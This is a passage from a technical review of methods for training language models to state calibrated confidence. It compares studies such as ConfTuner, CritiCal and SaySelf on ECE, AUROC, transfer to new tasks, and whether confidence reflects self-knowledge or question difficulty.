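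By this measure, models could summarise their uncertainty well only when they could see samples of their answers. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.084 when it summarised 20 samples, better than the 0.096 it scored when it reasoned about the possible answers without any. Its greedy answer alone scored 0.091. On 36% of the questions, it listed several possible answers when it reasoned, even though its samples all gave the same one. A later version of the work, *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, 2026), reports that explicit fine-tuning also failed to solve the problem.

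These findings cast doubt on SaySelf's premise that a model can learn to describe its spread of answers without sampling them. The task in these findings is harder than SaySelf's, though, because the summary has to convey every plausible answer and its likelihood, while SaySelf's rationales can be useful if they identify just the main point of doubt.

Finding out what caused the model's confidence requires an intervention, because comparing its rationale with samples can't show this. Researchers could, for example, tell the model that the Howard Centre is in Welwyn Garden City and see whether its doubt about the location disappears and its confidence rises. They could also replace the rationale with one that expresses no doubt and have the model state its confidence again. Xu and colleagues report neither test.

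Work on recognising emotions shows why such tests matter. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes a system that names the facial movements behind its judgement, such as a raised brow. When the researchers removed a movement from the system's internal representation, a text generator trained to name the active movements dropped it from the explanation only 6% of the time. The generator was mostly naming movements that tend to occur together. A SaySelf model could similarly learn to express doubt about the location when asked about obscure buildings, whether or not its own samples disagreed about it.

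Other evidence is more favourable to models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much better a second model can predict the first model's behaviour after reading the first model's explanation. The explanations improved predictions at every level of stated confidence. Among the leading commercial models, they helped more when confidence was high, even though confidence didn't predict whether the answers were right. Smaller open-weight models showed no consistent pattern. The explanations were about the models' answers rather than their doubts, so the results apply only indirectly to SaySelf.

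A model may also have no single internal uncertainty for a rationale to describe. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) estimated the internal confidence of seven models in three ways and compared the estimates with the certainty conveyed by the models' words. How faithful the same reasoning appeared depended on the method. A rationale that matches the spread of sampled answers could therefore look unfaithful by another measure.

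### Reasoning before the number

Even if a rationale describes the model's internal state inaccurately, writing it could still improve the confidence that follows. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested a similar idea without fine-tuning. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and controlled how long it reasoned before it stated an answer and a confidence. If it stopped too early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

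Compared with no reasoning, a few hundred tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of text raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy only rose from 51% to 53%, so the better ranking didn't depend on better answers. Semantic entropy from ten separate answers, which used a similar number of tokens, had an AUROC of 0.89.

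Podolak and Verma then had GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning and predict DeepSeek's answer, and used the spread of its predictions as another measure of uncertainty. With the longest reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 of DeepSeek's own confidence. They conclude that the model can't read its uncertainty directly and has to explore possible answers in text first.

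The experiment supports the second part of that conclusion better than the first. Miao and Ungar's probe results suggest that a model can have this information without using it when it states a confidence. The two scores in the DeepSeek experiment were about equally good at identifying wrong answers, but they often differed on individual questions, with a rank correlation of only 0.57, so DeepSeek may have used information that wasn't in the text.

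### Training only the number

Unlike SaySelf, *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* trains only the confidence. The model produced ten solutions to each of about 750 GSM8K training questions, and the label for each question was the percentage that were correct. The model then learned to write that number after one of its own solutions.

The loss is

$$L=-\sum_{t\in T_c}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},q)+\lambda\sum_{t\in T_r}\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}),$$

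where T_c contains the positions of the confidence tokens and T_r those of the reasoning and answer. The optional second term is the penalty for moving away from the original model, p_θ₀. The main experiments set λ to zero, so nothing in the loss told the model how to reason or held its reasoning in place.

| Model and test | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
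|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 0.506 | 0.813 | 0.207 | 0.057 | 227 | 289 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 0.496 | 0.630 | 0.473 | 0.178 | 417 | 559 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.496 | 0.677 | 0.193 | 0.055 | 250 | 292 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 0.599 | 0.603 | 0.379 | 0.259 | 445 | 478 |

Llama's confidence went from useless to quite informative on GSM8K without any rationales. The ranking improved less on MATH-500, and Qwen barely improved there.

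Llama's solutions were short when it was confident. When it gave its lowest confidence, they were nearly five times as long as the original model's average, and most contained phrases such as "let me double-check". Some of this pattern must come from the questions, because hard problems need longer solutions and also deserve lower confidence. But the confidence training seems to have contributed too, because when Llama was trained with random labels instead, its solutions were 49 tokens shorter on average, which removes most of the 62-token increase.

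The same test shows that ECE is a poor measure of what the model learned. Training on random labels still lowered ECE by roughly 0.10, only about 0.05 less than training on correct labels did. A model can get much of that improvement just by lowering its confidence overall.

The model states its confidence after reasoning, so stating low confidence can't cause it to check its work. The checking might lower the stated confidence, or something the model computes earlier might cause both. The study supports the second explanation, because Llama's calibration was broadly similar whether it stated its confidence before or after reasoning, whereas DeepSeek needed to reason first. Training may have taught Llama to use information that an untrained model has but doesn't use, although the two experiments differ too much to establish this.

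Low confidence can also trigger a second attempt. When Llama stated a confidence of 0 to 30 before reasoning, the researchers prompted it to try another approach. Accuracy rose by 55 points on the 143 questions where it had stated a confidence of 10. However, asking for confidence first had lowered Llama's accuracy, so some of this gain may only have made up for that drop. Some low-confidence replies also fell into long, repetitive loops.

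Self-checking doesn't tell the reader why the model is unsure, so it isn't a rationale. Its one advantage over SaySelf's rationales is that no other model wrote it for Llama to imitate.

### Learning from critiques

In another approach, a different model writes the explanation after the first model has stated its confidence. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a student model answer 2,000 questions and state its confidence in each answer. GPT-4o then compared each response with a reference solution and wrote a short critique explaining why the confidence was appropriate, too high or too low. In one example, the student wrongly answered no when asked whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. GPT-4o suggested a confidence of about 20%, because the conclusion was wrong and the student had expressed doubts along the way.

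The student then trained to produce GPT-4o's critique from the question, its own response and the confidence. It never trained on an improved confidence statement. In the test, it was asked only for an answer and a confidence, so any improvement had to carry over from judging confidence to stating it. The method needs only one response per question, and training took about half an hour on one GPU.

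Zong and colleagues compared it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on two sets of labels. "Hard" labels were 100% for right answers and 0% for wrong ones, and "soft" labels were 80% and 20%. Each cell in the table gives ECE, then AUROC. The DeepSeek model has 7 billion parameters and reasons at length, and MATH-Perturb contains altered mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Untrained | Hard labels | Soft labels | CritiCal |
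|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 0.226, 0.612 | 0.216, 0.616 | 0.193, 0.629 | 0.179, 0.644 |
| DeepSeek-7B, StrategyQA | 0.261, 0.559 | 0.242, 0.509 | 0.235, 0.597 | 0.176, 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-Perturb | 0.609, 0.571 | 0.617, 0.558 | 0.611, 0.562 | 0.588, 0.593 |
| DeepSeek-7B, MATH-Perturb | 0.480, 0.274 | 0.487, 0.270 | 0.467, 0.301 | 0.432, 0.328 |

CritiCal did best in every row, but by small margins. The accuracies that Zong and colleagues report imply test sets of only about 230 questions, which gives each StrategyQA AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.04. In both StrategyQA rows, CritiCal's lead over soft labels is smaller than this error. On ComparisonQA, a set of simple factual questions, CritiCal had almost no effect. Zong and colleagues think this is because critiques need a chain of reasoning to work on.

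Higher accuracy may explain most of the drop in expected calibration error (ECE). On StrategyQA, DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 8.3 points and its ECE fell by 8.5. Qwen's accuracy rose by 3.9 points and its ECE fell by 4.7 on the same benchmark. On MATH-Perturb, Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.2 points and its ECE fell by 2.1.

On MATH-Perturb, DeepSeek tended to give its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones, and training on critiques only raised AUROC from 0.274 to 0.328. The trained model was right 69% of the time, so stating 100% confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of 0.31, better than its actual 0.432.

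Zong and colleagues emphasise that the student was better calibrated on these problems than GPT-4o, whose ECE was 0.526. This is not very surprising, because GPT-4o had the reference solution when it wrote the critiques but not when it was tested. A teacher that has the answers can identify misplaced confidence without being well calibrated itself. The student can't identify its own misplaced confidence through prompting alone. When Zong and colleagues asked models to critique and revise their own confidence over several rounds, calibration improved slightly on mathematics and got worse on factual questions.

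## Transfer to unseen tasks

A model that learns to state its confidence on trivia questions will later face questions about contract law, requests for code and questions that nobody can answer. The training is worth much less if the skill works only on trivia. A new task can differ from the training questions in several ways, often at once:

- The subject can change, for example from trivia to law.
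- The question format can change, for example from multiple choice to open answers. The model's replies may then change format too, as they did in Cacioli's MMLU test.
- The questions can be easier or harder, which changes how often the model is right.
- Some questions may have no answer, so the model's confidence should be low whatever it says.
- The user can ask for a different judgement, such as which of two questions the model is more likely to get right.

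### Why a change in accuracy upsets calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 familiar questions and gets 60 right. It states 80% confidence for half of its answers and 40% for the other half, and each figure matches its accuracy on those answers. It then answers 300 harder questions and again gets 60 right, or 20%. Suppose its stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so that two-thirds of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones get 80%.

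| Stated confidence | Familiar: right | Familiar: wrong | Familiar: accuracy | Harder: right | Harder: wrong | Harder: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 80% | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 40% | 20 | 30 | 40% | 20 | 180 | 10% |

AUROC is 0.71 on both sets because it depends on how confidence is distributed among the right answers and among the wrong ones, not on how many there are of each. ECE rises from 0 to 0.33.

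If the model's accuracy changes from a to a′ in this way, an answer that used to deserve confidence c now deserves c′, where

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}.$$

In the example, the last factor is 0.25/1.5, or one-sixth, which turns a confidence of 80% into 40% and 40% into 10%. A developer who knows the model's accuracy on the new task can make this correction, which doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. The model can make the correction only if it can estimate from a question how hard the new task is.

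The problem also affects corrections that developers apply after training. *BaseCal* (2026) tested temperature scaling, which rescales a model's scores by a single number fitted to graded answers, and found it failed when accuracy differed between datasets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Similarly, GPT-3 was underconfident on easy questions after Lin and colleagues trained it on hard sums.

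### New subjects, new formats and unanswerable questions

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested several of these changes on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. After the model answered a question, they asked it whether the answer was correct, with "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and used the probability of "ii" as its confidence. The results therefore show whether a learned ability to judge correctness carries over to new tasks, but not whether a model would write a suitable percentage.

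The training set had about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets, covering science, common sense, reading and some mathematics. Each model answered under greedy decoding, and a grader marked its answers right or wrong. The main test was MMLU, in its usual multiple-choice form and in an open form without answer options. On the open form, training on 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000, and using more than about 5,000 made little difference.

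Kapoor and colleagues compared a probe on the model's frozen features with two versions that also fine-tuned the model with LoRA, one of which used the yes/no prompt. The probe alone beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice questions. Good results on open questions required LoRA, and the version with the prompt did best.

LoRA can also move the model too far from where it started. To limit this, Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty for the difference between the original model's token probabilities p and the fine-tuned model's probabilities q. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

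$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

Averaged over the six models, the penalty reduced ECE from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%. It mainly corrected the scale of the confidence scores and did little to improve their ranking.

The training set contained almost no social science, yet the trained models' confidence was about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because economics exam questions look much like those in other subjects.

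Transfer between formats was harder. Models trained with LoRA and the prompt on one format did almost as well on the other as models trained on it directly, although transfer from multiple choice to open answers was harder than the reverse. The probe did not transfer well from multiple choice to open answers. Even a probe trained on open answers did worse on them than a LoRA model trained on multiple choice.

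ConfTuner's results also suggest that frozen features limit transfer. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama's final state, and it nearly matched the full method on HotpotQA. On GSM8K, which neither was trained on, the classifier's AUROC was 0.652, compared with 0.701 for the full method.

Kapoor and colleagues tested their models on SelfAware, a dataset that mixes unanswerable questions with answerable ones. The trained models gave the unanswerable questions lower confidence than the untrained models did, and they were well calibrated on the answerable ones. The training data did not include unanswerable questions as a separate category.

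A small coding test gave different results for ranking and calibration. The test had 62 easy problems from the website LeetCode, and the training set had no programming tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
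| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

All three models became much better at ranking their solutions, but two became slightly worse calibrated. Llama solved only two problems, so its AUROC is very uncertain. Its ECE of 0.464 is clearer, because at that accuracy it means Llama's average confidence was between 43% and 50%. Kapoor and colleagues had already rescaled the confidences with a temperature fitted to their training mixture, but they could not have learned from that mixture how badly the models would do at programming.

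### ConfTuner beyond HotpotQA

Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other datasets. This time, the models wrote out their confidence. The accuracy column shows the trained models' accuracy, which was about 30% on HotpotQA.

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 78.5% | 0.190 | 0.128 | 0.503 | 0.701 |
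| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 72.0% | 0.190 | 0.039 | 0.602 | 0.682 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrategyQA | 66.8% | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.625 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 37.0% | 0.377 | 0.196 | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 86.2% | 0.131 | 0.130 | 0.511 | 0.584 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 55.2% | 0.430 | 0.355 | 0.622 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 67.6% | 0.220 | 0.182 | 0.606 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 42.8% | 0.479 | 0.348 | 0.652 | 0.693 |
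| Ministral-8B, GSM8K | 70.8% | 0.293 | 0.213 | 0.513 | 0.670 |
| Ministral-8B, TriviaQA | 60.3% | 0.372 | 0.174 | 0.508 | 0.739 |
| Ministral-8B, StrategyQA | 62.0% | 0.281 | 0.182 | 0.513 | 0.515 |
| Ministral-8B, TruthfulQA | 43.2% | 0.575 | 0.272 | 0.554 | 0.691 |

Neither ECE nor AUROC got worse in any of the 12 cases, but two of the improvements were negligible. Qwen's ECE on GSM8K stayed at 0.130, only slightly better than the 0.138 it would have had by stating full confidence every time. Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.515, so its stated confidence was still almost no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

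Llama's result on TriviaQA is impressive. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Llama's average confidence must have been within about 4 points of its accuracy, which was 33% on HotpotQA and 72% on TriviaQA. It had learned to state higher confidence on the trivia questions, which were easier for it, and had not just learned to write numbers around 33%.

Calibration can also be worse on a new task when accuracy is similar. Llama was right about as often on TruthfulQA as on HotpotQA, but its ECE on TruthfulQA was nearly five times as high and its AUROC was only 0.574. The questions in TruthfulQA invite common misconceptions, so a model can easily give a wrong answer with high confidence.

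Li and colleagues also trained a version of Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA. When both versions were tested on GSM8K, their confidence separated correct from incorrect answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.704 and 0.701. However, the version trained on HotpotQA stated confidence that matched its accuracy less closely, with an ECE of 0.128 compared with 0.075 for the version trained on GSM8K.

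Transfer in the other direction was worse. After training on GSM8K, Llama's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.655, compared with 0.688 without training. Its ECE there fell from 0.480 to 0.231, so ECE alone would not have shown that its confidence scores had become worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

Stating the confidence before the answer was only slightly worse than stating it afterward on HotpotQA, but it did more harm on new tasks. It raised Llama's average ECE across the four other datasets from 0.125 to 0.204, although it lowered ECE on GSM8K.

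### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that training a model to state how likely its answer is to be right did not reliably improve its ability to pick which of two questions it is more likely to get right, or vice versa. Yet a model with the first skill should also have the second. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, both much more capable than most models in this kind of research.

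The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GSM8K and TriviaQA. The model answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became the training answer. Steyvers and colleagues used mapped agreement as the confidence label, meaning the accuracy of answers with the same level of agreement across the ten attempts, and added random noise of up to 5 points in either direction. For the comparison task, the model learned to pick which of two questions had the higher agreement.

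How agreement among a model's sampled answers converts to accuracy depends on the dataset. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that eight matching samples out of ten might mean only 35% accuracy on MMLU-Pro. On an easier test, the same agreement could mean much higher accuracy. When this conversion was left out, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.23 to 0.40 on new questions from the training datasets, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 when it was included. AUROC barely changed.

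Training with noise made no clear difference to either score, but it increased the number of different confidence values the model wrote on TriviaQA from 12 to 81.

The tests on new subjects used TruthfulQA, medical questions from MetaMedQA and legal questions from LegalBench. These are GPT-4.1-mini's scores when it rated single answers, with AUROC first and ECE second.

| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
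|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.58, 0.33 |
| Rating single answers | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.20 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.58, 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76, 0.13 | 0.79, 0.15 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Training on single answers improved the ranking on all three tests, though much less than on training datasets such as GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Calibration improved on medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA.

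A change in accuracy may explain the TruthfulQA result. Steyvers and colleagues removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, to get a more even spread of labels. This lowered the model's accuracy on the training sets and on the test sets from the same sources. But they used every question in TruthfulQA, where each question has two options and guessing is right half the time. The filtering also makes the gains on the training datasets look larger than they would be on unfiltered questions. ECE on GSM8K fell from 0.75 to 0.04, but it started so high partly because the model got so many of the filtered test questions wrong.

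Training on comparisons did not help the model rate single answers. Its average AUROC fell by 0.02, which could be chance, and its ECE did not change. Training on single answers did not help with comparisons either. When the model got only one of two questions right, the probability that it picked that one changed by 0.00 on average (95% interval −0.02 to 0.03). Improvement was possible, because training on comparisons raised this probability by 0.05 on the same new subjects.

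Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines instead of one sense of confidence that it can use for both. With ConfTuner, by contrast, Llama could switch from percentages to words without losing much of its ability to rank answers, probably because the judgement was still about one answer and only the wording changed.

Training on both single answers and comparisons gave the best AUROC on all three new subjects. Compared with training on single answers alone, it raised AUROC by 0.03 and lowered ECE by 0.04 on average. Joint training used both sets of examples, so some of the benefit may have come from having more data. For Llama-3.1-70B, joint training gave similar gains on single answers but did worse on comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

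Training on a wider range of subjects also helped. Models that learned to compare questions from only one dataset improved little on the others and sometimes got worse, as when a model trained on TriviaQA was tested on GSM8K. Kadavath and colleagues had likewise found that training on four tasks transferred better than training on trivia alone.

### What the model falls back on with unfamiliar questions

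Calibration may get worse on new tasks because the model relies on a different kind of information there. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. A probe, trained together with LoRA, read the confidence from the model's final layer. As in Kapoor and colleagues' work, the model did not write its confidence itself.

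For each question, they compared this confidence with two properties of the original model. One was its accuracy, defined as the probability it gave to the right option. The other was its consistency,

$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H}{\log M},$$

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. A model that gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others has an accuracy of 1% but a consistency of 0.88.

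The models were always trained to predict accuracy, but they learned to do so only on questions close to the training data. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical specialties and tested on others, its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test problems were similar to the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

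When Yax and colleagues tested the models trained on arithmetic on questions about science and medicine, the models' confidence went back to following consistency. The less similar in meaning a question was to its 100 nearest training questions, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy (correlation 0.49).

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns to report how concentrated its answers are, which works on any subject, and also learns how well it does on particular kinds of question, which works only on similar ones. The first ability appeared early in training and the second later. Longer training on one dataset may therefore mostly improve the model's confidence estimates on familiar kinds of question.

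On an unfamiliar subject, such a model would assign high confidence to a mistake it makes every time, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. In the medical test, Qwen never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although it almost always chose the wrong option on many questions. This could help explain why TruthfulQA is difficult for ConfTuner. But the evidence is indirect, because Yax and colleagues tested short factual questions without reasoning, and their training left the models unable to answer questions.

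### Whether the skill survives later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a model again to teach it new facts or adapt it to a particular job. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affected Qwen3-4B's stated confidence. They taught the model facts about 200 invented authors, then asked it TruthfulQA questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They compared several training methods, including their own, FINCH.

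| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −13.9 points | +14.7 points |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 points | +14.9 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 points | +9.1 points |

A rise of 14.7 points is 0.147 on the usual Brier scale, which is large. LoRA did not protect against such increases, even though it leaves the original weights fixed. Lower accuracy could explain most of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning, because a 13.9-point drop in accuracy would by itself add 13.9 points to the Brier score of a model that always stated 100% confidence.

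FINCH provides better evidence that the confidence itself got worse. It takes smaller training steps when the loss is high, setting the learning rate η for a batch with loss L to roughly

$$\eta=\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{L}},$$

where κ is a constant. Prashant and colleagues derived this rule from an upper limit on how much a single step can make the model forget. With FINCH, TruthfulQA accuracy fell by only 2.6 points but the Brier score rose by 9.1, so most of that rise probably came from less suitable confidence.

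Other measures of confidence can also change after fine-tuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 scores, based on token probabilities or on differences between outputs, with six models and three tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning made the scores worse at ranking outputs by quality in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. Of these changes, 43 declines and 47 improvements were statistically significant. Developers could not tell from the original model whether a score would improve or worsen. Fine-tuning a model for another purpose could therefore make confidence labels based on agreement out of date.

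*Continual Calibration* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on one task after another can damage its uncertainty estimates faster than its accuracy. The paper studied conformal prediction, in which the model returns a set of answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate. After fine-tuning, the cutoff for including an answer was out of date, but the model still had the information it needed. Storing some examples from each task and using them to reset the cutoff usually brought the rate back to within two points of its target.

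None of these three experiments began with a model that had been trained to state its confidence, so they can't show how long that skill lasts. Still, their results give developers good reason to test confidence again after any further fine-tuning. Keeping some graded questions from earlier tasks would make this easy, and mixing confidence examples into the new training data might help preserve the skill.

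### Transfer results compared

The table gives results on tasks or topics outside the training data. Where a study used several models or tests, the figures are simple averages, which can hide failures such as Ministral's on StrategyQA. Comparisons between rows mean little because the studies used such different models and questions. CalibSFT, from Wang and colleagues, is the only method in the table that worsened the ranking on new tasks, though it nearly halved ECE.

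| Study | Training data | Test data | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Addition and subtraction | Questions with many right answers | Brier 0.341 (constant confidence) → 0.220 |
| Band and colleagues, supervised stage | Paragraphs on trivia topics | Paragraphs on biomedical topics | ECE 0.625 → 0.389 |
| *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Llama | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AUROC 0.496 → 0.630; ECE 0.473 → 0.178 |
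| Wang and colleagues, CalibSFT alone | Mathematics | Eight general question sets | AUROC 0.657 → 0.612; ECE 0.469 → 0.255 |
| Kapoor and colleagues, yes/no token | 16 datasets without programming | 62 programming problems | AUROC 0.567 → 0.784; ECE 0.546 → 0.413 |
| Li and colleagues, ConfTuner | HotpotQA | Four other datasets | AUROC 0.563 → 0.663; ECE 0.307 → 0.196 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, single answers | MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA | TruthfulQA, medicine and law | AUROC 0.65 → 0.70; ECE 0.22 → 0.19 |
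| Steyvers and colleagues, both tasks | The same | The same | AUROC 0.65 → 0.74; ECE 0.22 → 0.14 |
| Yax and colleagues, written number before, probe after | Science, medicine or arithmetic | Other topics in the same dataset | Correlation with accuracy 0.04 → 0.73 |

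## Own knowledge or question difficulty

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC can't show whether a model's stated confidence draws on anything about itself or only on how hard the question looks. A trained model might write 95% after naming the capital of France and 30% after naming the signatories of a minor nineteenth-century treaty. Both numbers may be well calibrated, but someone who had never used the model could have guessed something similar, because capitals are much more widely known than the details of minor treaties.

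A model that bases its confidence on how difficult a question looks will be too confident when the question looks easy but the model lacks the fact. It will be too cautious when the question looks obscure but the model has the fact.

### What each explanation predicts

If trained confidence reflects question difficulty, the model has learned which topics and wordings tend to go with its wrong answers. If it reflects self-knowledge, the confidence level depends on the model's own state, such as whether it has stored the fact or how strongly it favours one answer.

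A model can also check a proposed answer against what it knows about the world, but another model with the same knowledge could do this just as well. Evidence for privileged self-knowledge therefore has to show that a model judges its own answers better than an equally capable model that sees the same text.

| Situation | Question difficulty | Checking the answer | The model's own state |
|---|---|---|---|
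| The model gives two different answers to one question | Same confidence | Different confidence | Different confidence |
| An equally capable model rates the same answers | Does as well | Does as well | Does worse |
| The model learns an obscure fact and states its confidence before answering | No change | No change, with no answer to check | Confidence rises |

### What the labels reward

Some confidence labels give a model no reason to look beyond the question. Let π(x, a) be the probability that answer a to question x is right, and let p(x) be its average over the answers the model gives to x. A model that always writes p(x) has a higher expected Brier score than one that writes π(x, a), and the difference is

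$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[(\pi(x,a)-p(x))^2\big],$$

the variance of π among answers to the same question. This is the most that a model can gain by telling its answers apart.

Suppose the model answers "Sydney" eight times out of ten and "Canberra", the correct answer, twice. If it states 20% confidence after every answer, its Brier score is 0.16. If it states 10% after "Sydney" and 60% after "Canberra", its score is 0.04, which is much better. But when the label is the success rate, both answers are labeled 20%. Stating 10% and 60% then gives a mean squared error of 0.04 against the labels, while stating 20% regardless of the answer gives an error of zero.

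Matching group accuracy requires even less of a model. GPT-3 could match its labels in arithmetic by recognising the type of question, such as a sum of three numbers. Success rates reward a model for separating the questions it can answer from similar ones it can't, but it could do that either by noticing features that make a question difficult or by using its own state.

Training rewards a model for considering the answer only if the confidence labels differ between answers to the same question. Single grades, agreement and CalibSFT's mixed labels all differ in this way. They still don't require self-knowledge, because a model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can give "Sydney" low confidence by checking it against that fact.

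### GPT-3 against hand-made rules

Lin and colleagues tested whether simple rules could explain GPT-3's stated confidence. They fitted a logistic regression to the same confidence labels, using only the number of digits in the question, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear probe on embeddings of the questions and answers to predict which answers were right. The GPT-3 model in this comparison expressed its confidence using five arbitrary names instead of percentages. Lower scores are better. The last row of the table repeats the constant baseline from the main experiment.

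| Source of the confidence | Multi-answer MSE | Multi-answer MAD | Multiply-divide MSE | Multiply-divide MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trained to write one of five names | 29.0 | 24.0 | 12.7 | 10.6 |
| Hand-made rules | 29.7 | 31.2 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| Probe on embeddings | 31.2 | 30.1 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On multi-answer questions, GPT-3's MSE was only 0.7 points better than the rules' MSE, a difference too small to support any conclusion from a single training run. Its advantage on MAD was larger. The percentage version had done much better on these questions, so using it would have made the comparison look more favourable to GPT-3.

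GPT-3 clearly outperformed the rules on multiply-divide, but so did a constant confidence level. The rules were a weak comparison because Lin and colleagues fitted them only to addition and subtraction, so they couldn't capture the fact that multiplication is harder. A person would know that without any access to GPT-3. The experiment shows that three crude features don't fully explain GPT-3's confidence, but a good general sense of which arithmetic is hard still might.

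The probe is also weaker evidence for self-knowledge than it first appears, because its embeddings came from a separate version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to measure similarity between texts. Lin and colleagues expected embeddings from the original model to give similar results. But the probe they ran shows that the text of a question and answer contains clues to whether the answer is right, and another model or a person can read that text too.

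They also checked whether GPT-3 had simply learned to put its answer's token probability into words. Across the multiply-divide sub-tasks, the errors of the two measures were only moderately correlated, so the stated confidence was not a copy of the token probability. But this isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge. The token probability is the most direct sign of how strongly a model favours its answer, and on multiply-divide it had a lower MSE than the trained model's stated confidence, so training had left some of that information unused.

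### Training with the answers swapped

Kapoor and colleagues tested this more directly. They compared the problem to judging how often a friend makes mistakes in several foreign languages. You could record the friend's error rate in each language and learn to recognise the languages by sound, or you could learn the languages and catch the mistakes yourself.

To test whether the model was relying on its own knowledge or on question difficulty, the researchers kept each training question and the label that said whether the model had answered it correctly, but replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. A question the model had answered correctly was therefore paired with a wrong answer but still labelled "correct". Because the answers no longer helped predict the labels, the model could learn only which kinds of questions tended to be labelled "correct".

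The resulting model did surprisingly well, about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but significantly worse than a model trained with LoRA on the real answers. So question difficulty accounts for a good part of what this training teaches, but the model also learns from the match between question and answer.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on embeddings from two general-purpose text models. These did about as well as a probe of the answering model's frozen activations. So a successful probe doesn't show that a model has special information about itself, because another model's representation of the same text may be just as informative.

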